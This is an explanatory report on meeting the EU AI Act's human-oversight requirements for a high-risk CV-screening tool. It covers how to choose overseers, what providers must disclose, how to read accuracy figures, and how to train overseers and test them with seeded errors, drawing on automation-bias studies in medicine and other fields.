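The Act does not require employers to make these measurements. A questionnaire could show whether the recruiter is aware of automation bias, but not whether that awareness changes any of her decisions. The table restates each ability in Article 14(4) as something an employer could observe.

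| Ability in Article 14(4) | What would have to be measured | For the recruiter |
|---|---|---|
| (a) Understand capacities and limitations, monitor operation | How well she predicts where the system fails, and how quickly she notices a change in its behaviour | Whether she expects trouble with long career gaps, and how many wrong rejections pass before she reports a sudden rise |
| (b) Remain aware of automation bias | How often she makes the system's mistakes after seeing its output, compared with how often she makes them without it | How many suitable applicants she turns down after seeing the tool's rejection, and how many when she reads the applications first |
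| (c) Interpret the output correctly | The share of outputs whose meaning she can state correctly | Whether she knows that a 62 is a rank and not a probability |
| (d) Disregard, override or reverse an output | Hit rate and false-alarm rate, set against the system's error share, and the share of her reversals that take effect | Whether more than half of the decisions she reverses were wrong, and whether those applicants get their interviews |
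| (e) Intervene or stop the system | Whether she stops it when she should and leaves it running when she should, and how long a stop takes | Minutes from the first clear sign of a fault to the last automatic rejection, in a drill |

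## Choosing overseers and giving them the information they need

Before the logistics company can measure its recruiter's hits and false alarms, it has to decide which of its AI systems need an overseer, who should oversee them, and what information to give that person.

### Which systems need an overseer

The competence rule in Article 26 applies only to high-risk systems, but employers may have more of these than they think. Legal 500's *AI In HR* (2026) summarises the Commission's draft guidance, under which the classification of an employment system depends on how much it influences decisions in practice. A tool that only ranks applicants can therefore be high-risk even if a recruiter formally makes every choice. Other typical examples are tools that assess performance, support decisions on promotion or dismissal, allocate tasks or monitor employees. At the logistics company, a route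 planner is probably high-risk if it gives the best routes to the drivers with the best records, but probably not if it only puts delivery stops in order.

In *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) similarly advises organisations to oversee a system as if it acted alone when people rely heavily on its recommendations. One of its examples is a tool that police in Durham, England, introduced in 2017 to rate suspects' risk of reoffending. Officers made the final decisions but frequently followed the rating.

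Some systems should not be used, even with an overseer. The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026), a self-assessment tool for EU institutions, treats a frequent need for human correction as a sign of deficient design, and advises against using such a system until its maker has fixed it. The recruiter's review helped most with the worst tool, but too many errors remained to justify buying such a tool.

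### Which person to choose

The Act doesn't specify what kind of professional an overseer should be. Experiments tend to test one occupation at a time, so comparing occupations has to start with what people in each one know.

| Candidate | Well placed to judge | Badly placed to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Expert in the field (the recruiter) | Whether this applicant suits this job, and whether the tool's stated reason makes sense | Whether the provider's test data resemble the company's applicants, and whether a jump in rejections is a fault or chance |
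| AI specialist (a data analyst) | Accuracy figures, changes over time, faults in the data the tool receives | Whether a particular forklift driver would do the job well |
| Line manager (the head of a depot) | What the job demands, and how the people hired turned out | Applicants the tool rejected, whom she never meets, and fairness when she urgently needs staff |
| Second reviewer (another recruiter) | The same things as the first recruiter, with fresh eyes | Whatever both recruiters know too little about |

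The EDPS checklist calls for people qualified in the relevant domain. That seems right for single decisions, because only someone who can assess an application without the tool can tell when the tool has misjudged it. But expertise in the field is not enough. The EDPS paper cites a 2023 study in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from an AI system. When the suggestions were wrong, accuracy fell significantly among radiologists at every level of experience. The paper also describes IBM's Watson for Oncology, which sometimes recommended unsafe or incorrect cancer treatments. Many of the doctors who were supposed to catch these errors lacked the time, the tools or the understanding of the system to challenge it.

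The line manager has the most power to act on a problem but also the strongest reasons not to. In 2025 the Commission's Joint Research Centre published experiments with 1,400 professionals, set in human resources and lending. Some participants worked without AI recommendations, while others received them from either a system designed to reduce bias or one that was not. The EDPS reports that participants were no more likely to follow the fair recommendations than the unfair ones, and that they tended to put their company's interests before fairness. A depot manager with six unfilled shifts would feel more pressure to do the same than someone in a central office.

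The effect of adding a second reviewer depends on who has the power to reverse a decision. The results below are for the same tool and recruiter as before (80 errors in 1,000 decisions, a hit rate of 50% and a false-alarm rate of 10%), joined by colleagues who perform equally well, work independently and make unrelated mistakes.

| Who can reverse the tool's decision | Errors corrected | Errors added | Total errors afterwards |
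|---|---|---|---|
| One recruiter, working alone | 40 | 92 | 132 |
| Either of two recruiters | 60 | 175 | 195 |
| Two recruiters, only if both agree | 20 | 9 | 69 |
| Any two of three recruiters | 40 | 26 | 66 |

Letting either of two recruiters override the tool alone greatly increases the total number of errors. Requiring both to agree brings the total below the tool's own 80 errors but leaves 60 of those uncorrected. Asking a third recruiter to settle disagreements takes about 206 extra readings and corrects twice as many of the tool's errors. An employer that cares most about wrongly rejected applicants might well find the extra work worthwhile.

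In reality the recruiters' mistakes will be related, because they have similar training and may share a prejudice against people who change jobs often. If they always made the same mistakes, the total would be 132 under every rule. The second reader should therefore not see the first reader's verdict, and someone with a different background may be more useful than a close colleague. For decisions with a high impact on people, the EDPS checklist recommends independent checks by more than one person and a documented way to break ties. It also applies the tie-break to disputes between an overseer and a system that reports high confidence in its output.

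Splitting the job is probably the best arrangement for the logistics company. The recruiter reviews single decisions, the analyst watches the weekly totals, and someone senior makes sure that both can act. Article 26 allows this, since it uses the plural "natural persons". A small firm without an analyst could ask the provider for monthly statistics, although the provider would then be reporting on its own product.

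### Interface's three tiers

In *An operational framework for AI literacy in the workplace* (25 August 2026), the think tank Interface proposes sorting staff into cumulative tiers by how much they need to know about AI. The framework assigns people to tiers based on what they do with AI and what depends on it, regardless of their seniority or technical background.

| Tier | At the logistics company | What the person should know | What the employer keeps on file |
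|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | Everyone, including contractors | What AI is, which systems the company uses, what can go wrong and whom to tell | A record of awareness training or something equivalent |
| L1 | The marketing assistant who drafts posts with a chatbot, the temp who has to use the route planner | What the system can do and where it fails, how to check its output, when to escalate | Training records for the specific system, and a written reason linking the training to roles and risks |
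| L2 | The recruiter | How to monitor the system, recognise malfunction and drift (a gradual change in performance), detect bias, and intervene or override; how to tell high-risk from prohibited uses | A documented assessment of competence and the oversight assignment, reviewed at least yearly or when the system changes |

Recruiters, as well as the legal department, should be able to tell high-risk uses from prohibited ones, because a recruiter could be the first to see that an update now infers emotions from video interviews, which the Act bans in the workplace with few exceptions.

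Interface presents the tiers as a way to carry out Article 4. That works for L0 and L1, but the amended Article 4 does not require an assessment of whether a particular recruiter is competent. The legal basis for that assessment is Article 26, which Interface says the oversight tier complements. An employer that adopts only the first two tiers may be doing enough for now, but it will still face the hardest part in December 2027.

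The brief includes no test for L2. It cites a 2024 review of AI literacy scales, which found that the validated ones were built for students and the general population, and that few had been tested beyond basic validity. Interface therefore advises against certificates for now, because they could become a box-ticking exercise and encourage untested courses. The L2 objective also covers only the system. A person could meet all of it and still be unable to recognise a good forklift driver, so the employer has to add a requirement for knowledge of the field. The EDPS checklist suggests an up-to-date competency matrix for each role, which could include both kinds of requirement.

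### Authority, time and support

Between 2014 and 2019, Poland's public employment services used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three categories, which decided how much help each person received. Advisers had the authority to override it, but according to the EDPS paper, they had excessive workloads, too little training and no clear guidelines on when to do so. Some local managers discouraged or forbade overrides because they feared scrutiny from higher authorities. The advisers formally had authority, one of the four things that Article 26 will require, but they could hardly use it.

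Targets can have the same effect as a ban. Australia's Robodebt scheme of 2016 to 2019 compared welfare recipients' reported income with tax data and often issued debt notices when the two differed. Staff were formally responsible for checking the notices, but management put volume ahead of accuracy, and many employees processed them without proper review.

Under the remedies in the EDPS checklist, the employer states in the job description that the overseer may override the system, and lets her halt the whole system without risk of reprisal if she suspects a systemic fault. The employer also caps her workload per shift, gives her no other tasks while she is overseeing, and schedules breaks after high-stakes or emotionally demanding decisions.

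Protection from reprisal also has to cover an overseer's mistakes. The EDPS notes that people may hesitate to override a system because they fear the consequences if it later proves right. Even a recruiter whose overrides improve on the tool's decisions overall will sometimes be wrong, and an employer that reprimands her for every mistaken override teaches her to confirm whatever the tool recommends.

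The checklist gives no figure for the workload cap, but an employer can work one out. Suppose the tool makes 2,000 decisions a week. A recruiter who works 37.5 hours and spends all of them on review has about 67 seconds for each decision. If a proper reading takes five minutes, she can review 450 a week, and the company needs between four and five recruiters to review everything. With fewer, it has to choose which decisions go unread, for example by reviewing all borderline rejections and a random sample of the rest. Many employers will find this uncomfortable because they bought the tool to save that time.

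*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) says an official checklist could require specific skills and set maximum durations for oversight tasks. It also warns that the possible requirements are endless, and that an authority could tick them all off without learning whether the oversight reduces any risk. This is a good objection to a checklist for all of Europe, but a weaker one to an employer's own list for one tool and one team.

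Support also includes decent working conditions. The EDPS gives the example of content moderators who work for social media companies' subcontractors. They have seconds to judge distressing material and often get no psychological help. Screening job applications is far less distressing, but an agency worker on a weekly contract may still hesitate to stop a system that her client paid for.

### What the provider has to disclose

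Much of what an overseer needs to know is in the provider's hands. Article 13 obliges the provider of a high-risk system to supply instructions for use that are "concise, complete, correct and clear" and comprehensible to deployers. In the amended text that Osborne Clarke reproduces, they must contain at least:

- the provider's identity and contact details;
- the system's intended purpose;
- the accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity that the provider has tested and that users can expect, with the metrics used and any known or foreseeable circumstances that could affect them;
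- known or foreseeable circumstances in which proper use, or foreseeable misuse, may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights;
- where applicable, what the system can do to help explain its output, and information for interpreting that output;
- when appropriate, how the system performs for particular people or groups;
- when appropriate, specifications for the input data, and relevant information about the training, validation and test data;
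- changes to the system and its performance that the provider planned in advance;
- the human oversight measures, including technical aids to interpretation;
- the hardware it needs, its expected lifetime, and its maintenance and updates;
- where relevant, how to collect, store and interpret the logs.

The intended purpose is the first item to read. If the manual describes a tool for office jobs and the logistics company uses it to screen drivers, the accuracy figure doesn't apply, and once Article 26 is in force, the company will also be breaking its duty to follow the instructions.

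Two qualifications weaken the list. Providers must report performance for particular groups only "when appropriate", which gives them room to leave it out. In hiring, it is hard to see when reporting it would be inappropriate, since discrimination is one of the main risks that oversight is meant to prevent. Providers must also disclose only the failure conditions that are "known or foreseeable", so a provider that never tested its tool on people with long career gaps can say it knew of no problem. Career gaps are common, though, so "foreseeable" should rule out most excuses of this kind.

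The information goes to the deployer, where it may stay with the purchasing department. An employer therefore has to make sure the recruiter gets the manual and time to read it. Article 13 will not bind providers of hiring tools until 2 December 2027. A company that buys one before then can ask for the same information in the contract.

### How to read an accuracy figure

Suppose the manual for the screening tool states an accuracy of 92%, measured on 10,000 applications. The recruiter should first find out what counted as correct. If the provider compared the tool with the decisions of past recruiters, the figure shows how well the tool imitates them, including any prejudices they had. A comparison with a panel of experts who read the applications afresh would be more useful.

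Next she needs to know how many errors the tool makes with suitable applicants and how many with unsuitable ones. Suppose 2,000 of the 10,000 test applicants were suitable for the job. The tool accepted 1,600 of them (80%) and rejected 7,600 of the 8,000 unsuitable ones (95%), so 9,200 of its decisions (92%) were correct. A tool that rejected everybody would have scored 80% on the same data, so 92% is less impressive than it sounds. Of the first tool's 8,000 rejections, 400 were wrong, or one in twenty.

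The logistics company gets many of its applicants from an agency that has already checked their licences, and half of them are suitable. Per 1,000 applications, the tool accepts 400 of the 500 suitable people and wrongly rejects 100. It correctly rejects 475 of the 500 unsuitable people. Its accuracy is now 87.5%, and 100 of its 575 rejections, more than one in six, are wrong. The tool works as it did in the provider's test, but each rejection that reaches the recruiter is over three times as likely to be a mistake.

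Accuracy can also fall because the mix of applicants differs from the mix in the test. Imagine that the tool is right about 94% of people with continuous careers and 74% of people with long gaps. If one in ten test applicants had a gap, the overall figure is 0.9 × 94 + 0.1 × 74, or 92%. At a company where four in ten applicants have one, it is 0.6 × 94 + 0.4 × 74, or 86%. The recruiter or the analyst can do this sum for their own applicants only if they have the figures for each group. That is the practical reason to insist on those figures, which Article 13 requires only when appropriate.

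Calculations don't help with cases that were very rare in the provider's data. The EDPS paper describes a fatal crash in 2016 in which a Tesla on autopilot failed to detect a white truck against a bright sky, an unusual condition that was underrepresented in its training data. Watson for Oncology raised particular concern in cases of rare cancers and atypical patients. In hiring, such a case might be a foreign forklift licence or a CV in an unfamiliar layout.

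The company can address this by testing the tool on its own applicants. Two or three experienced recruiters could read 200 past applications without seeing the tool's decisions, and the analyst could then compare their judgments with the tool's. If the tool agrees with the panel on 172 (86%), its true rate of agreement on such applications is probably between about 80% and 90%, below the declared figure. With 100 applications, the range would be too wide to show whether the true rate falls short. The test takes a few days' work and gives the recruiter a much better starting point than the manual does.

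### Whether explanations and confidence scores help

The evidence is discouraging on whether overseers catch more wrong outputs when the system gives reasons. A provider might also hope that showing how sure the system is will help.

In a 2021 experiment summarised in the EDPS paper, 220 clinicians chose antidepressant treatments for patients described in short case histories. Some cases came with a recommendation from a machine-learning system and one of several kinds of explanation. When the recommendation was wrong and the explanation was limited but easy to understand, the clinicians chose the right treatment significantly less often. This kind of explanation therefore did harm in cases where oversight is supposed to help. Because the experiment used written cases, it can't show how clinicians would behave with their own patients, whose history they know.

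A plausible reason is that people take an explanation of how the system reached its output as an argument that the output is right. "Rejected: no warehouse experience in the past three years" sounds sensible, but if the tool overlooked a job, the recruiter will find the error only by going back to the CV. An explanation should therefore be more useful if it includes something she can check quickly, such as the employment dates the tool extracted, shown next to the original CV. The EDPS adds that explanations usually clarify routine decisions and may not expose a model's limits in unusual cases, where the overseer needs help most.

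A confidence score is a different kind of aid because it is meant to show when to be suspicious. The EDPS recommends such scores and mentions them as a possible safeguard after describing the study of radiologists. That study shows that a safeguard is needed, but it doesn't show that confidence scores work. In principle, a recruiter could use low scores to choose which decisions to read, provided the scores are well calibrated. For example, when the tool reports 90% confidence, it should be right about 90% of the time.

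Calibration, like accuracy, may not hold for the company's applicants because the provider measured it on other people. A tool may be confident but wrong about a kind of career that was missing from its training data. The EDPS warns that systems often cannot assess the limits of their own abilities. The company can check the tool's calibration on its 200 re-read applications. If the panel disagrees with 12 of the 100 decisions in which the tool was at least 95% confident, the recruiter should not treat a high confidence score as a reason to skip reviewing an application.

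Even a sound score is of little use to someone who can't interpret it. Since 2010 the Basque Country has used a scoring tool to estimate the risk of severe violence by an intimate partner, at first in police work and later in court. According to the EDPS, judges and police officers often lacked the training to interpret the scores and were unsure how to take them into account, and in some instances they followed the tool's recommendations uncritically.

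### The draft European standard on human oversight

The Act leaves many of these details to technical standards. If the Commission cites a European standard for the AI Act in the EU's Official Journal, a provider that follows it is presumed to meet the corresponding legal requirement. The standard for Article 14, prEN 18229-3, is still a draft. The drafters first planned a single standard on logging, transparency and human oversight, which the German technology association VDE said would help with compliance. Human oversight now has its own part, and StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* describes a companion draft on transparency.

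The contents list of DIN's draft *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), from the German standards institute, groups oversight measures into retrospective review, intervention triggered by an alert, and continuous monitoring. It lists clauses on how quickly an overseer must react, overload and conflict, reviewing oversight assignments, and what a provider may leave to the deployer. Separate clauses cover disregarding, overriding and reversing an output.

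Two headings directly concern the choice of overseers. One covers "testing for automation bias", which goes beyond the awareness that Article 14 mentions. The other sets competency requirements for reviewers, but it is in the chapter on remote biometric identification. For hiring tools, the nearest heading is "training material for designated persons".

Even the finished standard will not specify whom the logistics company should appoint. According to *BS EN 18229-3 AI trustworthiness framework*, from the British standards body BSI, it is meant primarily for organisations that place AI systems on the market or put them into service. Employers will mostly benefit indirectly, if it leads providers to write better instructions. In the meantime, Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA, has offered practical recommendations on oversight, which it describes as provisional until the European standards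 are approved (AESIA, 2025).

The oversight standard is late. In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC (2025), two of the European standards organisations, adopted exceptional measures to have the key AI standards ready by the last quarter of 2026, including a small group to finish six of the most delayed drafts. The German edition of the oversight draft came out on 7 August 2026, and DIN took comments until 7 October. Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026) reported on 2 December that the first AI Act standard to reach the Official Journal was EN 18286, on quality management. At that point the oversight draft gave providers no presumption of conformity.

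A further delay to the standards would not give employers more time. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) stresses that the legislators chose fixed dates instead of tying them to the publication of standards. The logistics company must have a competent overseer for its screening tool by 2 December 2027, even if no standard exists by then.

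## Training overseers and testing whether they are competent

The logistics company has chosen its recruiter and given her the manual. Article 26(2) will also require it to make sure that she has the necessary training and competence. The company needs to test whether she is better at catching the tool's mistakes after a course.

### Official advice, and how many workers have had training

On 7 May 2025 the Commission published questions and answers on AI literacy. According to National Law Review's summary, an organisation should make sure its staff understand in general what AI is, how it works, which AI the organisation uses, and what opportunities and dangers AI brings. The organisation should also consider whether it is a provider or a deployer, how risky its systems are, and what the staff who deal with them need to know.

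These steps produce a reasonable syllabus for the marketing assistant. For the recruiter, her employer still has to work out what she needs to know about the screening tool. The 2025 text of the European Commission's *AI Literacy* explains Article 4 as it stood before the July 2026 amendment. *EU AI Act* (2026), from the German learning platform KI-Campus, welcomes that amendment as pragmatic. The steps still work as a plan for a course, but following them won't show that an overseer is competent.

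Most workers have not had even general AI training. Cedefop, the EU's agency for vocational training, surveyed AI skills in eleven Member States. Only 15% of workers had done any AI education or training in the previous year, according to *AI literacy in life sciences*, a guide by the software vendor Scilife. That figure includes every kind of AI course, so the share trained to oversee a particular system was probably far smaller.

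### Doctors who followed wrong advice after a 20-hour course

Some of the most direct evidence on trained people comes from medicine. *Trust or Verify?* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) sets out the protocol for a randomised trial of how far physicians follow ChatGPT when it is wrong. All 44 participants, from several medical institutions in Pakistan, had completed a 20-hour course on AI literacy, which is likely more training than most employers would give a recruiter. The course covered what large language models (LLMs, the technology behind chatbots) can do, how to write prompts, and how to evaluate the output critically.

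Between June and August 2025, each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six patients from written case descriptions. They could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o or ignore them. Half of the doctors received the recommendations unaltered. For the other half, the researchers inserted deliberate errors into three of the six recommendations, in random order so that nobody could spot a pattern. Three physicians scored the answers without knowing which group each doctor was in.

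The results are in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. "Adjusted" means after statistical correction for other differences.

| | Error-free advice | Advice wrong in three of six cases | Adjusted difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score for diagnostic reasoning | 84.9% | 73.3% | 14.0 points (8.3 to 19.7) |
| Cases with the right first-choice diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | 18.3 points (10.0 to 26.6) |

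These averages cover all six cases. If the doctors did equally well on the three cases without errors, the drop in the reasoning score on the other three was about 28 points. The doctors did not have to use ChatGPT, but about 70% consulted it, NEJM Clinician reports.

The trial shows that bad advice can still mislead doctors after a fairly long course that covers critical evaluation. Untrained doctors might have done worse, but the trial didn't include any, so it can't show whether the course helped.

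The study also had no group without AI, although KAUST's *Can AI Make Physicians Better at Diagnosis?* (2026), which announces a talk on this research, describes the comparison group as "unassisted physicians". A doctor who took all of ChatGPT's good advice and ignored the bad might still have scored lower with the flawed version, because it helped her on three cases instead of six. Part of the 14-point difference therefore comes from losing that help and not from automation bias.

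According to the same announcement, an AI-literacy course raised diagnostic accuracy by 27.5 percentage points in an earlier trial. But *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* reports that all 60 doctors in that trial had been trained beforehand, so the trial did not compare trained doctors with untrained ones either.

The 2025 trial shows a risk the recruiter may face, but it is weak evidence of how she would perform. It used written cases, a model that newer models have since replaced, and advice that was wrong half the time. A screening tool that is wrong in 8% of cases gives her much less reason to doubt it.

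### Why a little knowledge may increase reliance

A course might even make some people rely on AI more. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) showed 9,000 adults in nine countries pictures of aircraft and asked whether each aircraft belonged to their own military or an adversary's. After their first answer, most participants saw a suggestion from an AI system or a human analyst, which was right or wrong at random. They could then change their answer. Horowitz and Kahn also combined participants' experience with AI, familiarity with it and factual knowledge of it into one index.

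Among people who got the AI's suggestion, the estimated chance of switching was 20% for those with the least background in AI, 25% for those with a moderate amount and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn explain this with the "beginner's bubble", in which people know enough to feel confident but not enough to recognise a system's limits. If they are right, an introductory course could move a sceptical recruiter into the group most likely to switch.

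The evidence for that is indirect. The experiment compared different people at one point in time and trained nobody, so people with a moderate background may differ from the others in ways that training would not change. Switching also wasn't always a mistake, because the suggestion was sometimes right. Somebody who switches 16% of the time may be good at spotting wrong suggestions, or may just be stubborn. The top of the curve also depends partly on a very hard quiz, in which only 25 of about 9,000 people got both knowledge questions fully right.

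In *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser*, Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2024) studied whether people know how well they are doing when they work with AI. In their first study, 246 people used ChatGPT-4o on 20 logic problems from the American law school admission test. They solved 12.98 on average but thought they had solved 16.50. People who rated their own technical understanding of AI more highly overestimated their results somewhat more, but did not score better. The correlation with overestimation was 0.21, so self-rated understanding accounts for only about 4% of the differences in overestimation between people, and Fernandes and colleagues advise caution.

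In the second study, participants were about as overconfident without ChatGPT as with it, so the tool should not be blamed for their overconfidence. They expected a bonus for estimating their score accurately, but those with ChatGPT overestimated it by 3.8 problems and those without it by 3.9. ChatGPT did improve their answers.

More important for oversight, participants in the first study were almost as confident when their answer was wrong (77 on average, on a scale from 0 to 100) as when it was right (82). A recruiter with similar instincts could barely use her own confidence to tell which decisions to recheck. Overconfidence may also be harmful in itself. In an earlier experiment, *Knowing About Knowing* (2023), people who overestimated their performance relied on an AI system less appropriately than those who judged themselves accurately.

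### Training and aids with better results

Some training changes what people do. In *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026), an AI literacy workshop improved how students regulated their use of an LLM during a science task. That is closer to what an overseer needs than a better quiz score, although students doing an exercise are in a very different situation from recruiters with a queue of applications.

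*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared people at the United States Military Academy with the general public and found the military group better calibrated in its views of AI and less prone to automation bias. The paper argues that training in decision-making, combined with AI-specific training, can reduce that bias. The result is consistent with this argument but doesn't prove it, because the academy selects its students as well as training them.

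Changing what the screen shows can help trained overseers further. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a 2026 trial, gave 72 AI-trained physicians six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations contained deliberate errors. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, an accuracy rating from three LLMs of different families, shown with a traffic light. This group scored 7.6 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

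The result is encouraging, but the test probably favoured the traffic light. The researchers inserted the mistakes by hand, so the other three models had no particular reason to share them. When an AI system makes its own mistakes, similar systems may well make the same ones, and the light would stay green. An employer that wants to copy the idea should first test it on real errors from the tool it uses.

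Together, these studies favour practice over lectures. The recruiter should spend most of her training time using the screening tool. She should decide on applications, including some that were wrongly rejected, and then find out which wrong rejections she missed. *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026) describes a similar pilot in medical teaching, in which second-year students heard a lecture on what AI can and can't do and then worked through an exercise with a chatbot.

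### Why literacy questionnaires don't measure this competence

A self-rating questionnaire may be poor evidence that training worked, though many employers will be tempted to use one. Fernandes and colleagues used a questionnaire with 31 items, on which people rated their own technical understanding, critical appraisal and practical application. None of the three scores was related to how many problems people solved, or to how well their confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones.

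*How to Assess AI Literacy* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes self-ratings as misaligned with results on knowledge tests. In *The Pedagogy of AI Mistakes* (2026), students who rated themselves higher tended to do worse on five factual questions (a correlation of −0.39). The correlation was not statistically significant, and the published figures imply only about a dozen students, so the result shows little more than that a high self-rating does not guarantee knowledge.

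In the workshop study, students' ratings of themselves did not predict how they worked with the LLM or how well they did the task. The ratings also barely changed after the workshop, although the students' behaviour did. An employer that judged the workshop by comparing these ratings before and after would have concluded that it achieved almost nothing.

A test of knowledge is better than a self-rating. The Debrief's *AI Literacy* describes one called GLAT, whose 20 multiple-choice questions cover how generative AI works, how to apply it, how to evaluate its output, and ethics. But the recruiter could answer all 20 correctly and still not know that her tool handles long career gaps badly, or fail to recognise a good forklift driver it rejected. Even if she could do both, she might lose concentration later in the week. General tests are useful for deciding who needs a basic course. An employer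 who wants to know whether someone catches a particular system's errors has to test her with examples of them.

### Building a test with seeded errors

A seeded error is a known wrong output that an employer places among real ones to see whether reviewers notice it. Airport security uses the same method, with software that adds images of weapons to X-rays of passengers' bags.

The logistics company may already have cases for the test. If its panel has re-read 200 past applications to check the tool's accuracy, the 28 on which it disagreed with the tool are possible errors and the other 172 are possible correct decisions. The company should use only cases on which the whole panel agreed, because where the right answer is disputed, good judgement could be marked as a mistake. Panel members should not take the test themselves.

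Real errors are better than invented ones because they are as hard to spot as the errors she will meet at work. But 28 real errors may not include the rare failures that worry the company most, so the company should add a few of those by hand, such as a foreign forklift licence that the tool failed to recognise or a job it left out of the employment history.

The number of cases depends on what the company wants to prove. For example, it may want to show a hit rate of at least 80%. A recruiter whose true rate was exactly 80% would have a 4.4% chance (0.80¹⁴) of catching 14 errors out of 14. Since that is less than 5%, catching all 14 supports a hit rate of at least 80% with 95% confidence. Catching 13 out of 13 would not quite be enough, because the chance of that is 5.5%. If she catches 14 of 20, her true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 48% to 85%. That range includes both a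 recruiter who misses half of the errors and a very good one.

The same reasoning applies to false alarms, but the test needs more cases because the rates are lower. If her true false-alarm rate were 4%, the probability that she would review 74 correct decisions without wrongly rejecting any would be 0.96⁷⁴, or 4.9%. So to show that her rate is below 4%, she must review 74 correct decisions with no false alarms.

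Both results require a perfect score, so even good recruiters can fail. The last column below gives the chance of passing for a recruiter who is comfortably better than the standard, with a true hit rate of 90% and a true false-alarm rate of 2%.

| Result needed to pass | What it supports with 95% confidence | Chance that the good recruiter passes |
|---|---|---|
| All 14 errors caught | Hit rate of at least 80% | 23% |
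| At least 21 of 22 | Hit rate of at least 80% | 34% |
| At least 28 of 30 | Hit rate of at least 80% | 41% |
| No false alarm in 74 correct cases | False-alarm rate below 4% | 22% |
| At most 1 in 117 | False-alarm rate below 4% | 32% |

She would pass both of the two shortest tests only about once in twenty attempts. A pass is therefore strong evidence of competence. Because a single fail is weak evidence of incompetence, an employer should not take her off the job for missing one error in 14. It would do better to use a first test to find people who clearly fall short, such as someone who catches 5 of 20 errors, and to collect more results on everyone else.

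The 4% pass mark is the break-even false-alarm rate only for a tool that gets 8% of its decisions wrong and a recruiter who catches half of those errors. If she catches 80%, the break-even rate rises to about 7%, and 42 correct cases without a false alarm are enough to show that she stays below it. If the tool is wrong only 1% of the time and she still catches 80% of the errors, the break-even rate falls to 0.8% and the company would need 370 such cases.

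An employer also can't use a test of this size to find out whether a course worked. For an 80% chance of detecting an improvement in the hit rate from 50% to 70%, the employer would need roughly 90 seeded errors before the course and another 90 after. That is too many for one recruiter, but five recruiters with 20 errors each in each test would come close. The employer can therefore evaluate the course's effect on the team long before it can evaluate the effect on any one person.

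### Finding out why she missed an error

How to help a recruiter who misses errors depends on why she misses them. If she doesn't know what a depot needs from a driver, she has to learn more about the driver's job. If she judged the applicant correctly but deferred to the tool, the problem is automation bias.

To tell the two causes apart, the company can ask for one answer to each case before the tool's output appears and another after. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) used this design with 46 physicians, whose accuracy rose from 70.8% unaided to 82.6% with an LLM's answer. But when a source that the LLM cited seemed to support its answer, the physicians became more willing to accept that answer, whether it was right or wrong. If their own answer had been wrong and the LLM's was right, they adopted the LLM's answer 77% of the time with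 such support and 34% without it. If their own answer had been right and the LLM's was wrong, they kept their own 35% of the time with such support and 92% without it.

A drawback of this design is that a recruiter who has already committed herself to a view may defend it more firmly than she would in her normal work, where she sees the tool's verdict first. The company could ask for two answers in about a third of the cases, to diagnose the problem, and count only the other cases towards her hit rate.

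### Keeping the test realistic

A separate test with 20 errors and 74 correct cases takes nearly eight hours at five minutes per application. More than a fifth of the decisions are wrong, so the recruiter will soon notice that errors are common and search harder than she does on an ordinary day. This problem was worse in Qazi and colleagues' trial. At a realistic error rate of 8%, a test with 14 errors would need 175 cases and take almost two working days.

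Alternatively, the company can mix the seeded errors into her daily work. If she reviews 450 decisions a week and two of them are seeded, the share of errors hardly changes and she works under her usual time pressure. Testing her on fourteen seeded errors then takes seven weeks. The company doesn't have to seed any correct decisions, because her real work already includes hundreds every week. It can estimate her false-alarm rate by having the panel re-read the decisions she reversed.

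The software has to hold back seeded cases so that no letter goes out and no invented applicant ends up in the hiring statistics. The company should remove names and other identifying details from old applications, and take each case out of the pool once colleagues start talking about it. It should also tell the recruiter that it seeds errors, but not which ones or when. Secret tests would damage the trust she needs to report her own mistakes, and knowing that any rejection might be a test gives her a reason to keep reading carefully.

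How the employer uses the score also matters. If an overseer loses a bonus for missed errors but not for false alarms, she has good reason to reverse every borderline decision.

### How often to retest

There is little evidence on how quickly this skill fades, so any fixed interval between tests is partly a guess. Interface's schedule for overseers, yearly or when the system changes, is a sensible minimum. After an update, the recruiter may look for errors in the wrong places, because she has learned where the old version failed. She also needs a new test when the company starts hiring for a new kind of job or when she returns from a long absence.

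A recruiter who gets two seeded errors a week sees about a hundred a year. If she catches 70 of them, her true hit rate is probably between 60% and 78%, a much narrower range than a single test with 20 errors would give. But a yearly average can hide a decline. A recruiter who caught nearly everything in spring and little more than half by winter would still look acceptable, so the company should also compare each quarter with the one before. With 25 errors a quarter, only a large drop will stand out. If the drop is smaller, the company should seed more errors for a few weeks before drawing any conclusion about her.

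## Noticing wrong outputs in daily work

A recruiter who catches most of the seeded errors in a test has the skill to oversee the tool, but she may still miss wrong outputs in ordinary work. Most of the good evidence on how often professionals catch them comes from medicine, where a biopsy or a later scan often shows whether the doctor or the AI was right.

### Radiologists who followed wrong suggestions

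*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reports the experiment that the EDPS cites. In it, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a breast image looks, and saw a suggested rating for each. They believed the suggestions came from a new AI product, but the system was a simulation. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, but twelve of the next forty were wrong.

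| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong | Correct overall in the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 62% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 64% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 71% |

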